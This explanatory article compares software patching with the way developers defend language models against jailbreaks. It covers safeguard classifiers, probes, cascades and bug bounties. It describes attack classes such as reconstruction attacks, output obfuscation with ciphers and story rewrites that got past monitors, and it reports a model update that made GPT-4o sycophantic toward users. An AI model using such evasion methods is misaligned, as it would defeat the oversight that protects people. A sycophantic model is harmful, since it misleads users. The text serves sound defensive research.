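# Patching language models with safeguard classifiers and rapid response to new jailbreaks

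## What patching means for software and for a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give that help anyway. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a story or role-play, while others disguise its wording or spread it over several harmless-looking messages. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, and it worries developers more than a jailbreak that gets only one answer. Training doesn't prevent every harmful answer, so developers also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that score text for harmfulness and can block it.

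For decades, software makers have fixed newly found flaws by correcting the faulty code and shipping a patch. When someone finds a new jailbreak in a widely used language model, the developer can change several things, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the company's options: updating the reward models that steer training, adjusting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message), running classifiers on live traffic, and warning users or closing their accounts. These remedies take from hours to months, and they differ in how much else they affect.

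### The software patch cycle

Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a security or functionality problem or adds a capability. They write for organizations that install patches. Seen from the side of the developer who writes the patch, the cycle has six steps. A flaw in the Linux operating system, CVE-2018-7191 (CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), runs through all of them in the account that Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, give of it:

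1. Find. Linux did not properly check the name of a new network device before registering it, and a name with illegal characters could crash the whole system.
2. Grade. The developers judge how much damage the flaw allows. Here an attacker could knock a machine out, a "denial of service".
3. Fix. A developer added a few lines that checked the name and rejected bad ones.
4. Test. The attack should now fail, and everything that worked before should still work.
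5. Ship. The corrected code goes out to users.
6. Confirm. Somebody checks that the fix holds in practice. This one did not. The developer had taken a return value of zero as the only sign of a valid name, when any value from zero upwards meant success. The patched system therefore rejected most valid device names, which was a new denial of service, and a second patch had to correct the comparison.

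Developers prioritize vulnerabilities by severity. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, found that developers had a fix ready by the day of public disclosure for 88.1% of high-severity vulnerabilities, against 58.8% of low-severity ones. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a tradeoff between speed and testing. Shipping a patch quickly gives attackers less time but carries more risk of breaking something. Testing it first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, and the tests may still miss the problem.

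### How often software patches fail

Li and Paxson also provide the usual baseline for how often patches are faulty. They examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, and looked for vulnerabilities that had needed more than one code change. After excluding those where all the changes landed within 24 hours, they had 440 left and read 50 of them by hand. In 26 cases the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it introduced a new error, with four fixes counted in both groups. Extrapolating to the whole collection suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% were regressive, meaning that they broke something that had worked before. Roughly one vulnerability in nine got a fix with at least one of these faults.

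Both percentages are based on 50 cases read by hand. They are probably underestimates, because the search could find a follow-up change only if its description mentioned the original change or its CVE number. The median time to a second fix was 181.5 days when the first was incomplete and 33 days when it was regressive.

Qi and colleagues found smaller shares in a newer count. Among 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches on record up to May 2025, 641 (about 2.6%) had an incomplete fix and 119 (about 0.5%) had a fix that introduced a bug. The lower shares are not evidence of progress since 2017, because the newer count started from the patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. Li and Paxson had already warned that the database's entries may miss a follow-up fix, so they searched the projects' own logs too. Delays do look less severe in the newer data. Of the 518 incomplete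 fixes for which Qi and colleagues give an interval, developers finished 336 within a day, and Li and Paxson had excluded such quick cases from their sample.

Some faulty patches are never rechecked. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, ran demonstration attacks against the versions that security advisories listed as patched, and for 94 advisories the attack still worked. Wrong version numbers in the advisories would explain some of these cases. But in two packages the attack also worked against the newest release, and those releases had more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week.

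So a defense for language models should be compared with software patching, which fails fairly often. When a patch fails, developers can usually say exactly what went wrong because the fixes are small. The median security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed seven lines of code, and 70% of fixes touched a single file.

### Why retraining makes a poor patch

A language model learns to refuse through the same training that shapes the rest of its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for the models in ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model pre-trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Refusal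 training includes harmful requests among the prompts and rewards the model for declining them.

Safety training shifts probabilities by adjusting billions of numerical weights, without writing down a rule. The resulting tendency to refuse is strong for requests that resemble the training examples and weaker for requests in an unfamiliar form. Jailbreaks exploit this weakness, and a developer who wants to remove it has no particular lines of code to correct. Researchers can edit a model's weights directly, but their methods aim at precise changes such as correcting a single fact. *Patcher* (2026), a study of how to repair models with a secret trigger planted in training, describes these methods as often too narrow to fix a broad failure of safety training.

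That leaves training the model further, which is slow. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) says major model versions usually come out once or twice a year, citing the computing power, data preparation and long validation that each needs. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, releasing five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even at that pace, a jailbreak discovered the day after an update would keep working for weeks.

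Making a patch precise is perhaps a bigger problem than making it quickly. If the developer collects examples of a jailbreak and trains the model to refuse them, the model may still comply with the same request in other words or another language. It may also start to refuse innocent questions that sound similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for both failures. It uses 400 cases, fifty for each of eight open models, in which the model had actually given usable harmful help. Each case has 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, changes of punctuation or spelling) and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five that reuse the alarming words in an innocent context. A good repair makes the model refuse the original and its 19 variants and still answer the ten harmless ones.

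Canesse and colleagues then tried four methods of activation steering, which pushes the model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. Methods that did well on the harmful variants could still cause substantial refusal of the harmless neighbours, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, hardly changed. These results apply to steering. On retraining, Canesse and colleagues only repeat from earlier work that it can be costly and may affect unrelated behavior. But after any change to a model's behavior, a developer who checks only the attack and a general exam could see good scores on both and miss this kind of damage.

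Arif and colleagues propose something closer to a literal patch file. They train a short prefix of fifty artificial "tokens", placed before the user's text, to move an existing model's answers towards those of a safer model. For the open model Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, small enough to distribute like a software update. On toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, this method brought small open models close to the safer model. However, it needs a safer model to imitate, and there may not be one for a new jailbreak.

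### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case of a whole-model update going wrong did not involve jailbreaks, but it shows how an update can introduce side effects and how a developer removes them. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the problem.

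The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

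OpenAI tested the combined model before the launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Software regression tests have the same limitation, since they catch only the kinds of breakage that somebody thought to test for. It is hard to say what a complete list of such tests would contain for a model that holds conversations on every subject.

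Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought a full one would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

Neither rolling back the model nor changing the system prompt works well against a jailbreak. A rollback undoes a fault that the last update introduced, but a newly found jailbreak quite possibly works on the previous version too. Rolling back also removes the update's other changes. Changing the system prompt helps only if the model follows the new instructions, and a jailbreak more or less works by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

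### Classifiers around the model

Classifiers run outside the model and score text as it passes through the service. An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt, which helps when the answer looks harmless on its own. If a score passes a set limit, the service stops the reply.

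Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that have been either fine-tuned for the task or given instructions for it. The company can run several at the same time, each watching for one type of harm. When a classifier gives a high score, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt that steer the reply. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Running the classifiers takes computing power, since they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

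A classifier is attractive to patch because it is separate from the main model, with its own weights and version number. Replacing it leaves the main model unchanged, so any answer the new classifier lets through is one the model would have given before. If the new version blocks too much, the developer can restore the old one without losing anything else. Since each classifier covers one type of harm, an update for questions about weapons need not change the classifier that looks for spam. OpenAI had none of these options in April 2025, when the fault was in the same weights that produced the rest of ChatGPT's behavior.

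Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish patches and upgrades, which alone can eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality, from additional controls such as firewalls, which leave the flaw in place and make it harder to reach. By that standard a classifier is like a firewall, because the main model can still produce the harmful text. When Chamilo, a program for running online courses, turned out to let attackers upload dangerous files (CVE-2023-4226), its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, and 16 days later released a proper fix that filtered the files. A proper fix for a jailbreak would have to come from training the main model, with all the difficulties above, so the classifier may have to serve as a stopgap for a long time. The classifier has no faulty line of code to correct either. It is also a trained model, and retraining it can generalize badly too.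 But its mistakes come in only two forms, blocking too much and blocking too little, and a developer can count both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier scores every request between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold. It sees 1,000 harmless requests and 20 jailbreak attempts, all of which would succeed if not blocked. With the threshold at 0.8, it blocks 12 attempts and two harmless requests. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, is then 40%. The rate of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests (also called false positives), is 0.2%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier blocks 18 attempts and 15 harmless requests, which cuts the attack success rate to 10% but raises over-refusal to 1.5%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the change would raise the number wrongly blocked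 each day from 2,000 to 15,000.

Moving the threshold is the quickest change a developer can make to a classifier, because it takes no training. But it doesn't help against a jailbreak whose disguise also fools the classifier. If every attempt of a new type scores 0.2, about the same as the chemistry homework, a threshold low enough to block the attempts would block the homework too. The developer then has to retrain the classifier on examples of the new disguise until such attempts score, say, 0.9, while the homework's score stays the same. This retraining is the closest equivalent a language model has to the seven changed lines. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are well suited to such updates because they are trained on data generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Researchers use the term "rapid response" for making these updates from a handful of observed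 jailbreaks soon after they appear.

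## How constitutional classifiers are built and why the first design was replaced

Anthropic has used two designs for its classifiers against jailbreaks on weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which scored the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Testers then found jailbreaks that exploited this separation, so Anthropic changed the architecture. The 2026 design scores the answer together with the prompt and uses much less compute.

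Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because people without scientific training can't check whether an answer is correct, so they need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. A jailbreak that works on only one question doesn't give them that. The researchers had also tried training the main model on successful attacks, but in preliminary experiments what it learned didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to code. Classifiers looked more promising, provided that they used little enough compute to run on all traffic and that developers could adapt them to new attacks.

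### From a written list to training data

Developers first write the constitution, which consists of two lists in plain English, one of harmful topics and one of harmless topics. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers topics such as acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless list is longer and covers ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of household products and high-school lab work, as well as many topics unrelated to chemistry. Some of these are crimes, such as counterfeiting money, but they count as harmless here because this classifier covers only chemical weapons.

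Training on examples generated from the harmless list improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues found this by retraining the classifiers without those examples, leaving a fixed pool of ordinary text as the only harmless training data. The examples contain no attacks to learn from, but they probably help by lowering the scores that the classifier gives to innocent chemistry questions. When those scores are high, the classifier needs a high threshold, and more attacks fall below it.

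Sharma and colleagues turned the two lists into training examples with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to help with requests but not to avoid harm. The model wrote requests for all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and refusals make the training data worse, so another model filtered them out.

The examples at this point are plainly worded, but attackers disguise their requests, so the next step, augmentation, rewrites the examples without changing their meaning. Software translates and paraphrases them, varies the system prompt, applies known jailbreak techniques and combines these changes. Larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, as did those trained on more data or more kinds of rewriting.

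For an early prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, a process it calls automated red teaming. It left this data out of a later version because the examples meant to be benign were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy. The training data also included harmless text collected by outside contractors. Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for this.

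### Training the input and output classifiers

In the later version, both classifiers started as copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, made before it was trained as an assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results, probably because it had already learned an idea of harm that differs from the constitution's. For instance, an assistant may avoid all talk of explosives, while the constitution forbids only content about chemical weapons.

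Software places the user's text in a template that describes the task and stops just before the verdict, which the input classifier then predicts as the next word. Sharma and colleagues also trained this classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise arrange for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt, because the output classifier receives only the answer.

The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier produces a new score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues produced these scores by adding a small extra layer, called a value head, to the language model. Classifying by next-word prediction was more accurate in their tests, but the value head made live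 scoring simpler to build.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to learn a score for every position in it. Suppose that a harmful answer opens with three paragraphs of innocent background. If training matches every score to the final label, it teaches the classifier to raise the alarm during the background. Training can instead count only the highest score so far, which is closer to real use, since the service can't take back a decision to stop. But then each training step learns from a single position, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from one method to the other. If p is the classifier's own probability at a position, the training used

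(1 − ω) × p + ω × (the highest p so far)

where ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

An output classifier is not much use if it stops an answer after the dangerous part has appeared. To check for this, the researchers cut the answers in their automated tests at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. The text a user would have seen was harmful in only about 1.2% of the jailbreak attempts.

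An ordinary software bug caused a different failure. The prototype service sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester's report look at first like a universal jailbreak. Developers can patch this bug in the usual way because it comes from a faulty line of code, or something close to one. So they need to patch the software around the classifiers as well as the classifiers themselves.

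The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as large as the model they protected, and refused far too many harmless requests. The version built from Haiku was more practical and added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated this figure from 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's public prices per token. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input. The estimate assumes that the output classifier scores each answer once, when it is complete, which is simpler than scoring it as it is generated.

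### Updating by editing the constitution

This way of making training data also makes the classifiers easier to update. To forbid a new kind of content, developers add it to the constitution, generate examples, augment them and retrain the classifier, without first collecting and labeling real conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that this let them adapt the classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced wrongful refusals by adding harmless topics that an earlier version had blocked too often and retraining.

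A new jailbreak usually disguises a topic that is already forbidden, so the list of topics may not need to change. Developers can instead add the disguise to the kinds of rewriting used in the augmentation step and apply it to every forbidden topic. This turns one observed jailbreak into training data for the whole domain.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that introduced the method to the public, Anthropic claimed that it could rapidly adapt the constitution to new attacks. The week-long public demo that came with the post did not test this claim, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout to give participants a fixed target. One team found a universal jailbreak.

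### Two weaknesses of scoring prompt and answer separately

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that got past Anthropic's 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless context, and the model puts them together as it answers. The input classifier may miss the request because each piece looks harmless. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has the prompt can understand it. An attacker can combine the two.

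More training data can't fully solve the problem of disguised answers for a classifier that receives only the answer. If two answers have exactly the same words, but one is harmful because its prompt gave those words a second meaning, the output classifier must give both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The 2025 design relied on the input classifier to block prompts that set up second meanings before the model started writing, and a reconstruction attack is a way to hide that setup from the input classifier.

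The disguise also makes the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but when Cunningham and colleagues put the questions through two of these attacks, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Although a would-be weapon maker needs correct answers, the researchers treated the weakness as serious because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can probably find other disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

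### The decision to restructure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes what government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when they attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them far better access than a real attacker would have, including unprotected versions of the models, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with the institutes, and according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

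In response to the findings, Anthropic patched weaknesses to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead a model. It also improved the classifiers' detection of ciphers and made targeted changes against other forms of obfuscation. A more serious finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that the standard detection methods missed it. Anthropic decided that patching this single exploit would not be enough, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with "the underlying vulnerability class".

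Anthropic did not name the new architecture in that post. The one that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later is probably all or part of it, since their system addresses the same kind of attack and they thank both institutes for testing versions of it.

Software developers sometimes face the same choice. Blocking one exploit without fixing its causes may produce the kind of incomplete fix that Li and Paxson counted in open-source projects. A redesign can remove a whole class of exploits, but it takes longer than retraining a classifier on new examples, and the old design stays exposed in the meantime unless the developer also patches the exploit. Updating the constitution couldn't solve this problem, because no edit to the list or the augmentation step gives the output classifier access to the prompt.

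### Scoring the answer together with its prompt

The new design starts with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. While the main model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. Caching keeps the computation manageable because the classifier can reuse its earlier work on the prompt instead of processing the whole text again for every batch.

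Both types of attack are then easier to catch. In a reconstruction attack, the pieces often come together only when the model begins to answer, and the result tends to resemble codes that input classifiers already learn to block. The classifier now checks a disguised answer together with the prompt that set up the disguise.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of input classifier they already had, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran it on the whole exchange. Red teamers, whom Anthropic paid for successful attacks, found serious jailbreaks at less than half the earlier rate per attempt. But the safeguards cost 50% more than in the researchers' own version of the 2025 design, because that version had checked answers with a model smaller than Haiku.

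### Making the classifiers cheaper with a cascade

Most traffic is harmless, so using as much computation on every exchange as on the suspicious ones is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier scores every exchange, and a stronger one scores only those the small one flags. A flag from the small classifier triggers a closer check rather than a block, so it can raise many false alarms without affecting users. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

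The stronger classifier was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, and the small one was about a third of its size. About 10% of traffic went on to the stronger classifier. The system was about as robust as the single exchange classifier and cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated Haiku classifier and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of three, and the two-stage arrangement accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

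In a cascade, an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the stronger one. The small classifier also has to process all the traffic, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so the researchers needed a screening method that used less compute to save much more.

### Probes on the model's own activations

When a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to produce the next token and normally has no further use for them. They contain information about the text, including whether it is harmful, and a linear probe is about the simplest tool for extracting it. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

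p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum, called the logit, into a probability p. A positive logit means a probability above one half. Training finds good values for w and b.

Running a probe takes very little computing power because the main model has already done most of the computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

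Training a probe is difficult for the same reason as training the output classifier, because each exchange has only one label but every token needs a score. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. Logit smoothing averages the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. In live use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

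They also changed how much each position counts in training. In their softmax-weighted loss, a position's weight grows exponentially with its smoothed logit. For example, suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2. The weights are proportional to e⁻³, e⁻³ and e², so the third position gets almost 99% of the total. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has flagged the right place, and training hardly penalizes it for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty falls on the false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to stop an answer. If the same innocent opening appeared in a harmful and a harmless exchange, an unweighted loss would push its predicted probability of harm towards one half.

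Smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone, and better than the gradual shift to the highest score in the 2025 design. Probes also worked better with activations from all layers. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the best probe beat the cascade's small classifier and almost matched the stronger one, although it flagged more benign scientific requests.

The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their logits caught more attacks than either did alone. It also caught more than a combination of the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same data that they used for the test, which inflates the result somewhat. Equal weights did almost as well as the best ones, though, so the inflation is probably small.

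### The final system and its cost

The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges it calculates

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, for example, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. The Haiku classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one, so the final logit does not trigger a flag, at least if the threshold is zero or above.

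Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, running it alongside the existing system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic to see how it would perform. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The table shows how compute use changed at each step, relative to the researchers' own version of the 2025 design.

| System | What it scores | Traffic sent to a stronger classifier | Compute for safeguards |
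|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Prompt and answer separately | None | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Answer with its prompt | None | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Answer with its prompt | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe with Haiku classifier | Answer with its prompt | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

The final system thus uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the original. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because they refer to different main models, and the same safeguard adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

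Using less compute probably helps with patching too, since a developer can then run more of these separate classifiers. But the probe is less independent of the main model, and that independence is what makes classifiers attractive to patch. Its weights are fitted to one model's activations, so updating that model may require a new probe. The 2025 classifiers worked only on text, so they did not have this problem.

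Probes take few resources to train. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data, found that more didn't help, and could train several variants at once. The data came from the same constitution-based process used for the other classifiers. Developers can therefore still update the system by editing the constitution or adding a new disguise, then retraining both the probe and the Haiku classifier.

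### Similar systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two tiers of monitoring for biological threats. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) classifies it using a written taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy separates weapons work, high-risk research that also has legitimate uses, and general scientific explanation. The monitors scan the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

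OpenAI's topic classifier caught 96% of biology-related conversations, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. On a deliberately difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI preferred to catch more, even if that meant more false alarms.

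OpenAI's first tier sorts by subject, while Anthropic's probe already estimates harm. A biology student's homework would therefore normally reach OpenAI's reasoning model, but Anthropic's probe should clear most of it. Sorting by subject is easier to do reliably because the classifier doesn't have to judge intent. It should fail mainly when an attacker hides the subject.

OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and did not test them separately again for GPT-5. Monitors that work on text can be reused on a different model without retraining, unlike probes. OpenAI also has a "rapid remediation protocol" for finding, grading and fixing weaknesses after launch. AISI's testers found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it was patching the jailbreak.

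In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect attempts to use Gemini for hacking. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They tested their probes only on prompts, not on answers. Their main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks in long ones, because a harmful request of a few lines hardly changes the average when the rest of the prompt is hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

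Training directly on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found a cheaper solution by changing the probe's design. Their preferred version takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks.

Google DeepMind also tested a probe with a running average, following earlier Anthropic work. It missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary long prompts. Anthropic's 2026 probe uses a different training method, so the result may not apply to it. But Cunningham and colleagues limited the exchanges in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, while Google DeepMind's ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000. The comparison between Anthropic's probe and its separate classifiers therefore doesn't show how the probe performs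 on very long texts.

Google DeepMind's cascade instead uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and calls a larger model only for scores in between. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers have much more trouble manipulating a model's activations than its answers. Google DeepMind's results give this only limited support. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the preferred probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Hacking is particularly hard to classify because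 attackers and security professionals often ask similar questions, and a probe that scores only prompts can't take the answer into account. Kramár and colleagues leave training probes on answers to future work.

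## Finding a new jailbreak and grading how serious it is

A patch cycle starts when the developer learns of a flaw. Attacks on software often leave a sign, such as a crash or a strange log entry, but a successful jailbreak may look in the developer's records like any other conversation that the classifiers let through.

Anthropic planned for new jailbreaks when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expects to learn of jailbreaks that get past these classifiers from a bug bounty, from slower classifiers that run after the fact, and from hired threat intelligence. Government testers have also reported some.

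### The channels and what they can miss

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. Jailbreaks that worked on more questions and drew better answers earned more. If finding a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. According to a companion report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the rewards are also meant to bring in jailbreaks that people would otherwise keep to themselves or sell.

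Someone who wants to use a jailbreak has no reason to report it, though, and a seller may find a better price elsewhere. Anthropic planned to watch for jailbreaks on sale and to consider raising its rewards if the market paid more. A bounty program for universal jailbreaks also pays little or nothing for one that gets a single dangerous answer.

Outsiders may already know some working jailbreaks on the day a model comes out. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a second bounty program, for jailbreaks on hacking questions. It covers Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026 and withdrew three days later, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a separate bounty program, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 before the withdrawal and found eleven that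 worked. 0DIN promotes a scanner for this kind of test, so it has an interest in the result. Hall also does not grade the eleven, so the count doesn't measure how much harm they allowed.

Offline classifiers check conversations after they end. They can be larger and slower than the live classifiers because no user is waiting, so they catch more. They also let Anthropic estimate how often the live classifiers miss harmful content and how often they block harmless requests. But by then the user already has the answer, and Anthropic can search only the conversations that its retention and privacy rules allow. A disguised request can also fool the offline classifiers, leaving no record of a breach. Anthropic planned to check for this by running the offline classifiers on traffic from bounty participants, who it knows are attempting jailbreaks.

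For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and leaked API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. Keys from customers Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers matter most, since a thief who has one doesn't need a jailbreak.

Contractors are unlikely to see a jailbreak that stays private. Anthropic considered two such cases, in which an attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone or buys one from a small circle of sellers. It judged both unlikely, because the attacker would need to get the jailbreak well before bounty hunters or people who post jailbreaks online found it.

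That argument depends on how many different jailbreaks exist. If there are only a few, independent searchers will keep finding the same ones, and a private jailbreak won't stay private for long. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. With that many, an attacker and a bounty hunter could easily find different ones. The result may not carry over to models with strong classifiers.

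Government testers get further than most outsiders because developers give them more access. The US and UK institutes found the encoding jailbreak, described in the previous section, that led Anthropic to restructure its classifiers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside the testers. Tests before release can't cover techniques that people invent afterwards. A small team with privileged access also learns which attacks are possible, but not necessarily which ones attackers are using.

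OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5, its testing by the same two institutes and its remediation protocol serve much the same purposes.

### How long a jailbreak stays in use

Anthropic says in its safeguards report that it can often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new type of defense, which takes weeks to months. Anthropic reports that training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deploying it can add days.

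All of these times start when Anthropic already knows about the jailbreak. No one has publicly measured how long a jailbreak is in use before that. The closest figure is a forecast in the same report that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will generally be available for at most one day in every five to ten.

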